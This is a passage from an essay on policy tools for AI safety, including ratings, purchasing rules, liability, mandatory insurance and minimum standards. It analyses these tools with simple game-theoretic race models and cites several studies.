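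But the game assumes that a check reveals whether a product is safe, and real tests can miss a lot. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed.

Rating firms also need a reason to be strict. If developers pay them, they face the same temptation as credit rating agencies to keep clients by rating them leniently. Even an accurate rating of misuse safeguards could backfire by directing customers to the most permissive model, just as publishing failure rates might have directed drivers to New York's most lenient garages.

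A purchasing rule goes further, because buyers refuse any product that falls below a set standard. We can add such a rule to the race between two developers. Suppose the disaster risk is 50 percent, and buyers who control a share *g* of the prize wait for a safe product. Ignoring everyday profits, safe development spreads if

1/2 + *g* > 1.125(1 − *g*)

The left side adds up a safe firm's winnings against a safe and an unsafe rival, and the right side does the same for an unsafe firm. The rule works if *g* is more than about 29 percent.

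Large customers might be able to reach that share, since a few of them provide most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. They would need to agree on a standard, have outsiders test models against it, and keep to it even when an unsafe model was faster or cheaper. They would also have to want the protection, unlike the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic.

### Liability and mandatory insurance

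Liability can make harm to strangers expensive for the developer. In an extension of his model, Tsoy finds that the effect on safety investment depends on whether the liability is new. If the law only shifts existing liability from businesses to the developer, the developer raises its fees and safety investment stays the same. New liability makes preventing accidents more valuable, but it also makes AI less profitable, which reduces the reason to invest in it. Safety investment rises if training can prevent most accidents, and may fall otherwise.

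This assumes that courts can identify who is responsible. Bengio and colleagues point out that responsibility may be divided among the company that trained the model, the one that built an application with it, the business that deployed it and the person who used it. Limited liability also caps what shareholders can lose, however large the damages.

Mandatory insurance is meant to solve this second problem. The main idea of *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) is that premiums turn a possible future loss into a cost the company pays now. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. Its shareholders can lose only $5 billion, so a safeguard that halves the risk is worth $25 million a year to them. If the developer had to insure against the full harm, its premium would be at least $500 million a year, and the safeguard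 could reduce that by $250 million.

Insurance rewards a developer for adding a safeguard only if the insurer notices it and lowers the premium. Otherwise, insurance could make the developer less careful, because the insurer would pay for its accidents. Insurers can limit this by inspecting companies, refusing to cover careless ones and making those they do cover pay part of each loss. They sometimes fund research too. Car insurers, for example, set up an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. Trout also cites studies of environmental damage in which companies that could not pay for accidents took less care, and insurance requirements reduced this problem.

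Competition can weaken insurers too. Trout notes that some have charged too little for risk to gain market share, or encouraged customers to treat safety as a box-ticking exercise. He therefore recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophes, ideally from a single specialized insurer owned by the developers it covers. No developer could meet the requirement with an insurer it alone owned. Requiring insurance for ordinary product failures would add less, because customers already give companies some reason to prevent them.

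Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research. His proposal would be hard to carry out. Insurers have little experience from which to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and they might be unable to cover one. Because many businesses rely on the same few models, one fault could produce claims from many of them at once.

### Minimum standards

A minimum standard that applies to every developer removes the advantage of skipping the precautions it requires. In the race between two developers, with a disaster risk of 50 percent, each would earn 51 a round instead of 38.5 if both took precautions. Developers might therefore have a commercial reason to support such a rule, even though neither would take the precautions alone.

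Tsoy finds that a safety standard stricter than what the market already provides would increase safety investment, but that one that is too strict could drive the developer out of the market or stop businesses from using AI. He assumes perfect enforcement, which Alalawi and colleagues show can't be taken for granted. Tsoy also notes that in an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, weak safety rules could backfire.

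Who must follow the standard may matter as much as how strict it is. Lawmakers often exempt smaller developers to help them compete, but by Jagadeesan and colleagues' reasoning, this gives careless entrants an advantage over careful incumbents. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers can now also improve a model by giving it more computing power while it answers, so a dangerous model might fall below the training threshold.

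National borders create a similar gap. If a standard applied only to developers based in the United States, Chinese open-weight labs would be in the same position as the entrant with the looser limit. Lawmakers could apply the standard to every model sold in the country, wherever its developer was based, but the standard would be much harder to enforce against a model that anyone can download for free.
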